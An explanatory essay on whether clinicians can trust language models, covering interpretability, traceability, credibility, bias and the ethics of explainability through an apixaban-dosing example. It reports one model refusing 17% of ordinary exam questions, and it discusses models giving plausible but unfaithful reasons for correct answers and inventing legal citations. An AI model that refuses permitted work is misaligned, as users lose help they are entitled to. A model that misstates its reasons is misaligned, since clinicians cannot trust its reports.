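# Trusting language models in medicine: interpretability, credibility, traceability and the use of knowledge graphs

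## How a language model answers a clinical question, and what can be asked of the answer

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, that developers train on text to predict what comes next and then train further to answer questions. Doctors use these models to look up treatments, summarise research and draft notes, and patients ask them about symptoms and medicines. The models now answer most exam-style medical questions correctly. Even when an answer is correct, one can still ask what produced it, what source supports it, how much to trust it, and whether another patient in the same condition would have received the same answer. Evidence that answers one of these questions often does not help answer the others.

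### Exam scores and everyday use

The usual benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of fourteen models, the best MedQA score was 94.7%, up from 60.2% in 2022. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 28 model configurations on all 1,273 test questions in October 2026, with no documents to consult. The best configuration, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1, answered all but 40 correctly (96.86%).

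Models have more room to improve on other tests. On PubMedQA, where the model answers from a research abstract, the best 2026 score in *From Small to Large* was 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that scored between 94% and 97% on the MedQA questions they answered, but only between 50% and 66% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist board questions. One of the four, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also refused to answer 17% of the MedQA questions, and most of the questions it missed or refused were ones that all three other models got right. Exam questions are also easier than real patients' cases because, as Freyer and colleagues point out, they supply the four candidate answers and assume that the information given is enough to choose between them.

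How many doctors use these tools depends on what counts as use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered; 72% had worked at least one AI use into their practice. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. The journalist Simon Spichak cites a company estimate that 40% of physicians use OpenEvidence, a language model product built for clinicians. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. In a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, monthly use of AI for health information was 29%, up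 from 17% two years before.

### From training text to an answer

Training starts with an enormous body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

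A network trained this far continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of reasoning in medical language models, describes the usual second stage. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. People then rank alternative answers to the same question, and the developers train a smaller network to predict those rankings and adjust the model towards answers that the smaller network scores highly. If an answer includes an explanation, the people ranking it can reward the explanation for being clear and convincing, but they see only text and cannot check whether it describes what the model computed.

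When a doctor types a question, the model generates the answer one token at a time. For an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

Software picks a token according to the first set of probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce a different answer on a second run. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) raises this as a difficulty for anyone trying to explain these systems.

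A model's knowledge in the weights, or parameters, is whatever it can recall from training without any document in its input. A model can also give a correct answer about a drug that was not in its training text. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, asked four models which drug goes with which disease. Every model scored 100% on 24 textbook pairings, but the models did little better than guessing on pairings the researchers had invented. They also matched about 84% of 13 drugs approved in 2026 to the right condition, even though most of the models had finished training before the approvals. The researchers attributed this largely to the drugs' names, since a name ending in "-trelvir", for instance, marks an antiviral of the kind used against COVID.

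In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, such as guidelines or drug labels, and places the relevant passages in the model's input before it answers. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put the source passage for a set of invented facts into the input, accuracy rose from 20% to 100%. The material can also come from a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by labelled relations, in which each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (apixaban, inhibits, factor Xa). In both cases, the model processes the retrieved facts with the same parameters as the rest of its input, and its answer may still depart from them.

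Many current models also write out steps before or alongside the answer, called stated reasoning or chain of thought. These steps are tokens like any others, and they become input for the tokens after them, so they can affect the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the steps accurately describe how the model reached it.

None of this lets anyone look up why a model gave a particular answer. Its developers wrote the training program, which then set the model's parameters. Even a small current model such as Qwen 3.5 9B, which beat GPT-4's 2023 score on MedQA, has nine billion of them. Its developers can print any of these numbers, but none is labelled "creatinine" or "age over 80", and a single piece of medical knowledge is spread across a great many parameters that are also used for unrelated things. Sim and Chen say this scale and complexity make language models harder to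 interpret than older kinds of machine learning. The model is a black box, meaning that people, including its developers, can observe its outputs but cannot read off how it reached them.

### A right dose for a wrong reason

Suppose a doctor asks a language model how to dose apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, for an 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form and so raises the risk of stroke. Her serum creatinine, a blood measurement that rises as the kidneys filter less well, is 1.2 mg/dL. The model's answer is 2.5 mg twice a day, the reduced dose, "because of her kidneys".

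The US rule is in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, the brand name of apixaban, in the version of April 2025. For atrial fibrillation without certain heart valve problems, the usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The dose drops to 2.5 mg for patients with at least two of three characteristics:

- age of 80 or more
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

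She meets the first two criteria but not the third, so the dose is right but the reason given for it is wrong. A note in the same label rules out a dose adjustment in atrial fibrillation for anyone who meets fewer than two of the three, so kidney function alone would not have justified one even if her creatinine had been higher. The Australian product information, MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI*, has the same two-of-three rule and requires no adjustment for mild or moderate kidney impairment alone.

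The mistake is plausible, though, because her kidney function is moderately impaired. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which doctors often use to estimate kidney function, gives (140 − 82) × 58 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.2), or about 33 mL per minute. A busy doctor could find "because of her kidneys" sensible and move on, and this patient would not be harmed.

If the model dosed apixaban by kidney function alone, some patients would get the wrong dose. A man of 70 who weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL would get the reduced dose when the label gives him the full one, which would raise his risk of stroke. A woman of 84 who weighs 55 kg and has excellent kidney function would get the full dose when she should have half, which would raise her risk of bleeding. Nobody can tell from one answer whether the model doses this way.

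### What caused the answer

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out what caused a model's output. In the apixaban case, the model's computation may have depended on the patient's age and weight, with the wrong explanation added afterwards. It may instead have depended on her creatinine, or on a loose association in the training text between frail old women and small doses. If the model wrote the dose before the phrase "because of her kidneys", the phrase cannot have caused the dose, although the computation may still have used something about her kidneys.

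Ablation means removing one piece of the input or the system to see whether the output changes. For example, the doctor could delete the creatinine value and ask again several times. If the answer stays at 2.5 mg, the dose probably did not depend on that value. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes which factors produced the output and how. A plausible explanation, such as "because of her kidneys", is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

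The research literature does not keep these ideas separate. Mesinovic and colleagues define explainability as the ability to understand, "not just interpret", a system's decisions, and interpretability as how well its predictions can be read from the behaviour of its input features. They define transparency as covering disclosure of a system's motivation and design, and say an AI has trust when it meets certain confidence measures, though most people would expect trust to belong to the user. Their proposed faithfulness test checks whether an explanation agrees with clinical guidelines. An answer that cited this woman's age and weight would pass whatever the model had computed, so the test measures whether an explanation is correct rather than whether it is faithful to the computation. Sim and Chen treat a model's "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads to its conclusion, as equivalent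 to explainable AI.

"Interpretability" is most useful in its narrow sense of access to the real causes of a model's answer, and it should keep that meaning. "Explainability" can mean either this access or merely producing an explanation, and "transparency" can refer to anything from public documentation to readable code, so both terms are better avoided.

### Where the answer comes from

Traceability is the ability to follow a claim to its source, and an answer to the model version, inputs and documents that produced it. Suppose the model had added a working link to the FDA label beside the dose. The doctor could open it, find the two-of-three rule, confirm the 2.5 mg and notice that the reason was wrong. The answer would be traceable but still not interpretable, because the doctor would not know whether the label had influenced it or the model would have produced the same dose anyway.

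A hospital that looks into a bad answer months later needs a record of which model version gave it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru measured GPT-5.2 at 90.0% on a sample of MedQA questions for which an earlier study had reported 94.2%, and they attribute the difference to changes in the model over four months. Sometimes it is unclear which model replied. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model takes over when Claude Fable 5 declines a question, but all 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues logged came back under Fable 5's name.

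### Whether the answer deserves belief

Credibility is how much an answer deserves to be believed, given the model's record and the evidence offered. People can believe an answer more or less than it deserves. Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong.

An answer can be credible without being traceable. If a model had dosed apixaban correctly for thousands of varied patients, its answer of "2.5 mg twice a day" would be quite credible even without a source. That credibility would come from the model's record on the same task, whereas a high MedQA score is only indirect evidence that a model can dose apixaban correctly.

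A model's stated confidence also needs to be checked against how often it is right. Freyer and colleagues also tested "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. Two of them, JEV and Solar Decide, each gave an average probability of about 98% to the answers they rated at 90% or higher. JEV got 98% of those answers right, but Solar Decide got only 89% right.

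### Whether another patient would get the same answer

Bias is a systematic difference in answers between patients or groups that their clinical differences do not justify. According to the FDA label for apixaban, the way the body handles the drug does not differ by race, and no dose adjustment is required for race or ethnicity. If the model recommends 2.5 mg for this woman when the question describes her as white and 5 mg when it describes her as Black, with every other detail the same, clinical facts cannot account for the change.

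Unequal results between groups are not enough to show bias. More women than men weigh 60 kg or less, so a model that follows the label perfectly will reduce the dose for more women, which is justified because weight is a criterion on the label. A model can also be unbiased and still perform badly. One that recommended 2.5 mg for every patient would treat all groups alike but underdose most patients.

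The word "systematic" matters too, because answers vary by chance. When Freyer and colleagues put the same questions to each decision model three times, the least consistent model chose the same option all three times for 92.3% of the questions, and four models did so for every question. They did not repeat the runs for the models that generate text. If a model's answers vary from run to run, a single pair of differing answers proves little, and a tester has to ask about both versions of the patient many times before attributing the difference to race.

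## Whether clinicians need to know a model's reasons

In the apixaban example, the model gave the doctor the right dose but a wrong reason. If it had given only the dose, the doctor could still have checked it against the label, and the patient's treatment would have been the same. Some ethicists hold that doctors should not act on advice without reasons, while others think a good enough track record makes the reasons unnecessary. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Much of this debate concerns models that return a single prediction, such as a risk score, and not all of it applies to models that answer in prose.

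### The argument from responsibility

The main argument for requiring reasons has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician is responsible for the decision about a patient.
2. A clinician who is responsible for a decision must be able to judge the advice behind it.
3. Judging advice requires knowing the reasons for it.
4. Therefore clinicians should not use advice that comes without reasons.

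Few people dispute the first premise. Even Blackman and Veerapen, who reject a general requirement for reasons, oppose black boxes that make decisions with no clinician involved. But the premise does not cover many users of language models. When a patient at home asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with apixaban, no clinician makes the decision, and the patient would have to be able to judge any reasons the chatbot gave.

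The second premise depends on how much judging a responsible doctor has to do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that doctors cannot fully explain how an MRI scanner works but are still responsible for how they use it. Blackman and Veerapen think this is a poor comparison, because the radiologists who read the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare models with clinical guidelines instead. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them against what else they know about a patient.

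But a doctor can at least read in a guideline which patients it covers. From the apixaban label, for example, a doctor can see that a 70-year-old man who weighs 80 kg does not qualify for the reduced dose, without knowing which trials the thresholds are based on. If a model answers only "2.5 mg", the doctor has no such conditions to check. So the premise holds in a weaker form. Doctors do not need to understand how the advice was produced, but they do need some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

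The third premise is the weakest, because a doctor can judge whether to trust an answer without knowing the model's reasons. The doctor can check the answer, as when comparing a dose with the drug's label, or rely on the model's record with similar patients. Checking is quick when an agreed reference exists, but slow when the model suggests that a rare adrenal disease is causing a patient's tiredness and weight loss, since confirming that takes further tests.

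The claim that clinicians need to know a model's reasons is most convincing when the doctor and the model disagree. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review calls this situation "rationally irresolvable" if the model is a black box. Suppose the doctor suspects pneumonia and the model answers heart failure. If the model has been right in 95% of similar cases and doctors in 85%, accepting the model's answer is the better choice on average. But the doctor may know that this patient's ankles have been swollen for twenty years, and without the model's reasons cannot tell whether the swelling determined its answer. A reason given by the model would settle this only if it accurately reflected how the model reached its answer.

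Blackman and Veerapen argue that clinicians still don't need a model's reasons. A clinician who has other information about the case, they say, can weigh the model's answer against it, and one who has none could not assess the reasons anyway. They overlook a common case in between. A doctor who would never have thought of adrenal disease may still notice from the reasons that the model has misread the patient's potassium or counted a drug that the patient stopped taking last year. The argument from responsibility therefore supports asking for reasons when a doctor has no better way to check the advice, but not refusing all advice that lacks them.

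### Consent, appeals and errors

Patients must consent to treatment, and some ethicists think they cannot do so properly if nobody can tell them how the recommendation was reached. Opponents reply that consent has always required information about risks and benefits, not about mechanisms. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often treat people without knowing the cause of their illness, and cite estimates that up to two in three patients have a symptom for which doctors offer no biological cause.

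The consent argument is stronger when it is about values. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may reflect a judgement about how much pain is worth how much extra life, and neither doctor nor patient can find out whether it does. Durán and Jongsma blame such problems on a lack of choice, and would have the system rank several suitable treatments, with information on risks and side effects. That helps, but the ranking can still favour longer life over comfort. Doctors could also be under considerable pressure to follow it. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with them. A doctor using a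 language model can probe for hidden values to some extent by asking again on behalf of a patient who cares most about staying out of hospital.

Appeals raise a similar difficulty, especially over scarce resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care to someone else can hardly challenge the decision without knowing the reasons for it. Legal duties to explain vary, but the opponents reply that, ethically, a fair appeal needs good reasons for the decision, and a hospital can give those even if one of its tools is a black box. The hospital can do this only if the staff had reasons of their own. If they just adopted the model's ranking, it can only cite the model's past accuracy.

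One argument for knowing a model's reasons is that they can reveal errors. A well-known example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients in danger. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and whose weight for asthma they could correct.

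The philosopher Alex John London replies that the model was right about the question its data could answer, which was who dies given the usual care. The mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care most. That is a fair description of the error, but reading the model is still a good way to discover it. It was the researchers who needed to read it, before any hospital used it, so the example does not show that every clinician needs reasons for every patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that explanations can help developers discard a medically implausible model before an expensive trial, and that clinicians can report odd reasons they notice in single cases.

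### Relying on a good record

Opponents of requiring models to be explainable most often cite London's 2019 essay. For the case in favour, Blackman and Veerapen's review cites Luciano Floridi, who wanted to add explainability to the four usual principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice).

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand the causes at work in a bridge well enough that their explanations are a good guide to whether it will stand, but medical knowledge of causes is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until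 trials showed this was false. London concludes that careful testing deserves more weight than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk.

Durán and Jongsma provide a theory of why a good record is enough for belief. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, medical staff are justified in believing a system's result if a process that is right most of the time produced it. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four things can show that such a system is reliable:

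- comparison of its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- tests of whether its results depend on some artificial feature of the model
- a history of successful or unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief settles what to do. Two doctors may both accept a reliable system's prediction that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection, and still choose different treatment. To keep the baby safe, one may start antibiotics at once, while the other may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

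Véliz and colleagues object that a reliable system can become unreliable without anyone noticing. They imagine a model that has learned to rate patients who live near a toxic factory as more likely to have serious cancer. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may still rate these patients as high-risk, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused trouble. The patients would recover, so their operations would look like successes, and Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. They also point out an apparent contradiction in Durán and Jongsma's paper, which later calls transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability.

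### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Many proposed explanations come from a separate program that analyses the model. It may colour the regions of an X-ray that most affected the result, or list the patient's measurements in order of influence. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that such methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and caution against requiring explanations. They accept that the methods can help people study how a model behaves in general. For a single patient, however, the user usually has to guess whether the explanation makes sense. If the program colours a kidney, for example, the doctor does not know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place.

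Cinà and colleagues answer that this problem mostly affects images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. An entry in a health record does, so a doctor who learns that a prediction rested on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that is sensible. A language model's explanation is even easier to understand because it comes in sentences, but the doctor still does not know whether an explanation such as "because of her kidneys" describes how the model reached its answer.

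Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts these explanations, but concludes instead that important decisions should rest on models simple enough to read from the start. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be a readable model in its own right, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell when. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal as a burden of proof, under which nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no readable model is about as accurate. Under this rule, organisations would probably use black boxes for such decisions rarely, if ever.

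The proposal has little downside if readable models predict as well as opaque ones, and Rudin gives examples where they do. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Cinà and colleagues mention a medical example, a stroke prediction model that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as readable as an ordinary clinical scoring chart.

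Blackman and Veerapen reply with a point from mathematical optimisation. The readable models, R, are a subset of all possible models, A, so

best accuracy in R ≤ best accuracy in A

This is true, but the gap may be zero, and no developer finds the best model in A. Being able to read a model can also help developers improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but reading the results let the team correct mistakes in its data.

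This proposal does not suit language models well. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, weight and creatinine. A language model takes in free text, where the same fact can be worded in many ways, processes it with billions of parameters, and can answer almost any question. No readable model does all of this, so a hospital could easily show that it had no alternative.

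The proposal is more convincing for single tasks. The two-of-three rule on the apixaban label is already a readable model for choosing the dose. By Rudin's standard, a hospital should use that rule for dosing and use the language model only for questions that no such rule covers.

### How far a language model resembles a drug

London's comparison with aspirin and lithium is persuasive because doctors rely on these drugs without knowing exactly how they work. But Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, but developers keep replacing models with new versions, sometimes under the same name, as may have happened with GPT-5.2.

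Regulators also approve a drug for stated uses at stated doses, after trials of those uses. Doctors can ask the same language model about a rash, a drug interaction, a discharge letter or anything else, and researchers could not run a trial of every use. Even a good trial result may not carry over to another hospital. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images impossible for it to grade.

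Doctors who prescribe lithium also know why they are prescribing it, and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen think a doctor can do something similar with a black-box model by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. This is realistic for a model trained on the records of a few hospitals, but not for a language model trained on trillions of tokens of mixed text, because nobody can look up how many 84-year-old women with good kidneys that text covers.

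Despite these differences, London's main point still holds. Not knowing how something works is no reason by itself to refuse it, and a convincing explanation cannot replace a test. But London accepted black boxes only under conditions that resemble drug regulation. Each system should have designated tasks on which researchers have established its accuracy, much as a drug has approved indications. Before clinical use, prospective trials should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue afterwards. A general chatbot that answers whatever a doctor types does not meet these conditions, even if it scores highly on exams.

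A hospital could meet them for a narrow use such as dosing apixaban. It would use one fixed version of the model and enter patients' details in a set format. It would then test the model on many patients for whom the label and a plausible wrong rule give different doses, like the man of 70 with a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. A test on typical patients could miss a model that doses by kidney function alone, because that rule and the label often give the same dose.

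The number of cases matters as well. If a model makes no serious errors in n independent cases, the highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000. A trial would still have to show that patients have no more strokes or bleeds than under usual care. The hospital would also have to repeat at least the case tests whenever the developer changed the model.

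Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false one, since a hospital can ask for both. Reasons would add fairly little when a model has been validated for a particular use, but when doctors ask open-ended questions for which nobody has validated it, they have to check each answer, or its reasons if they can't check the answer itself.

### Written reasons from models and from doctors

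Most of these arguments date from before language models could write out long reasoning. In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025), Zohny suggested that such models may in some ways be more open than doctors. Zohny distinguishes understanding a system's internal workings from "reasoning transparency", the ability to set out in ordinary language the steps and considerations behind an answer. Zohny's example is Google's AMIE, a language model system that talks with patients and plans their care over several visits. It lists its concerns and the options it considered, and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. Doctors, by contrast, often rely on experience and quick intuition, and may be unable to say afterwards what led them to a decision.

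In a blinded comparison, between 89% and 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations agreed with guidelines, depending on the visit, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care doctors. Reviewers preferred AMIE's plan for themselves or their family in 42% of cases and the doctor's in 8%. The patients were simulated, and the comparison measured the quality of the plans, not whether the reasons given for them were the real ones.

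Zohny acknowledges that AMIE's reasons may be justifications made up after the fact, as experiments with other models suggest. One reply is that people do this too. London makes the same point about doctors, whose decisions can often be explained in several ways afterwards. If so, it is unfair to reject models for a fault that doctors share. But the comparison does not make a model's written reasons any more faithful, and Zohny thinks the guideline citations may deserve more weight because users can check them. One practical advantage of models is that testers can use ablation on them, running the same case again with one value removed, whereas a doctor would remember the patient.

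### When clinicians want reasons

Clinicians in one interview study wanted a model's reasons only in some situations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Senior clinicians would look at the reasons mainly when the tool's output differed from what they expected or gave them new information. Junior clinicians had more use for reasons, partly to learn from them. Explanations were often unnecessary for routine matters such as allocating beds. These findings fit the argument from responsibility, in which reasons seemed most necessary when the clinician and the model disagreed.

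Rahman and colleagues also showed the participants explanations from two methods that gave different factors for the same warning, or ranked them differently. The differences did not bother the participants much as long as the warning was right, and six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But every warning in the exercise was correct, so the study cannot show how clinicians would treat a persuasive explanation of a false alarm. The participants also described what they would do in a disagreement only in interviews, and the study did not observe them on a ward.

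Clinicians' trust also depends on the stakes. One senior doctor in the Australian study would trust such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that psychologists at a Danish online clinic took a similar view of a model that predicts which treatment a patient needs. Seeing the factors for and against a prediction, and its uncertainty, helped them trust the model, but only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview.

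Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. The staff wanted reasons they could act on. They also considered patients' social circumstances central to their own assessment of risk. All three studies used models that make one kind of prediction from a patient's data. A language model's reasons are longer and more fluent, and clinicians may respond to them differently.

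Clinicians ask for a model's reasons and also for evidence of how well it performs. The Danish psychologists wanted continuing data on the model's performance. Nittas, Ormond and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 experts for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology*. Participants thought that trust would probably increase if evidence were held to the same standard as for any other medical procedure.

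## How medicine differs from credit, law, aviation, software and mathematics

What people need from a model depends less on the stakes than on whether they can easily check an output before using it, how soon and how clearly errors show, whether anyone can undo the harm, who is responsible for it, and whether the person affected has a right to reasons. People who want explainable AI in medicine usually point to the high stakes. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), for instance, calls the ability to understand how and why a model produced an output "critical in healthcare settings". But airline passengers do not ask for the autopilot's reasons, even though a fault in flight software can kill hundreds of people at once.

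| Typical output | Cheap check before use | How errors show | Can the harm be undone? | Who answers for it | Right to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Yes, by computer | At once | Yes | The author | No |
| A ported program | Partly, by tests | Often in minutes, sometimes after years | Usually | The firm that releases it | Rarely |
| A refusal of credit | No | Wrongful refusals almost never show | Often | The lender | Yes |
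| A court filing | Yes for citations, partly for arguments | Often in weeks, because opponents look | Often | The lawyer who signs it | Yes, from the judge |
| Flight software | No | Clearly, and investigators follow up | Not after a crash | Manufacturer and airline | No |
| A diagnosis | Rarely | Late, unclearly or never | Sometimes | Clinician, hospital and sometimes the software's maker | Information for consent, seldom the model's reasons |

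### Proofs and programs

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In an early example of AI-written proofs, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, then AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which checked them.

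Lean accepts a step in a proof only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or steps already proved. It doesn't matter whether a model found the step through insight, a lucky guess or a bad argument that happened to reach the right conclusion, as with the apixaban dose. People still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved means the same as the original problem, but that statement is usually short enough to read. Mathematicians may want to understand the proof for its ideas, but they don't need to understand it to believe the result.

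Software is harder to check than a formal proof. When engineers use a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, they can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. These tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and some bugs stay hidden for years. When a bug does appear, engineers can usually reproduce it, find the faulty line and release a correction. They can also read the code, so they have little need to know how the model wrote it.

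Some medical tasks allow the same kind of check. A few lines of code could apply the apixaban label's two-of-three rule to a patient's age, weight and creatinine, and compare the result with the model's dose before the doctor sees it. The code would pass 2.5 mg for the 82-year-old woman, whatever reason the model gave. It could not show that the label's rule is the best one for her, because only studies of patients can support a rule like that.

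### Why a diagnosis has no checker

Doctors can confirm some diagnoses with a biopsy or a blood culture. These tests take time and some carry risks, so doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. If a model wrongly rules out cancer, the patient often doesn't get the biopsy that would reveal the error.

Treatment decisions are harder still to check. Let Y₁ be what happens to a patient who gets a treatment and Y₀ what would happen to the same patient without it. The effect of the treatment on that patient is

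Y₁ − Y₀

and nobody ever observes both terms. A patient who recovers after taking antibiotics might have recovered anyway.

Chance also hides errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that patients with atrial fibrillation have a 1.5% risk of stroke in a year on the right dose and 2.5% on a dose that is too low. A doctor with 40 such patients would have about a 55% chance (0.985⁴⁰) of seeing no strokes that year if every dose were right, and about a 36% chance (0.975⁴⁰) if every dose were too low. The doctor therefore learns very little from a year without strokes. When a patient on the low dose has a stroke, the doctor cannot tell whether the dose caused it, since on these figures 15 of every 25 such strokes would have happened anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 3,100 patients on each dose for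 a year.

Lenders have a similar problem. They find out which borrowers default, but not whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid, so a lender's model can reject good customers for years without any record of a mistake. But lenders' duties to the people they turn down are quite different from doctors' duties to their patients.

### Credit and banking

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if their connection to repaying a loan is unclear to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how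 or why a factor counted against the applicant.

US credit law requires a lender's stated reasons to be faithful to the factors that mattered, but they need not be convincing. If a lender's model refused someone because of a short credit history and the lender's letter gave low income as the reason, the lender would break the rule even if the refusal was sound. No comparable rule applies to a doctor who prescribes the right dose of apixaban and passes on a model's wrong reason for it.

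The rule is easy to follow with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. Suppose applicants who barely pass score an average of 30 points for length of credit history, 25 for existing debts and 19 for income, and a refused applicant scores 12, 20 and 18. The shortfalls are 18, 5 and 1, so the main reason for the refusal is the short credit history. The commentary accepts this method, but a lender can't use it with a language model, which doesn't assign points to each factor. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but would have to establish that those were the factors the model had used.

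The EU's top court took a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation.

Bank regulators have also wanted someone inside each bank to understand its models. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers challenge them. To validate a model, banks were to check whether its design made sense, monitor its performance over time, and compare its predictions with outcomes. This applied to models bought from vendors too, even when the vendor kept the details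 secret. The guidance was written for specialists with the time and authority to reject a model rather than for the clerk who tells a customer the result.

### Courts and aviation

Lawyers can check much of what a model gives them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when questioned. A search in a legal database would have shown in minutes that the cases did not exist. Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes longer, as does checking whether a real reference supports a medical answer. But in court, the opposing side's lawyers are paid to find such mistakes, while in a medical consultation nobody has the job of proving the doctor wrong.

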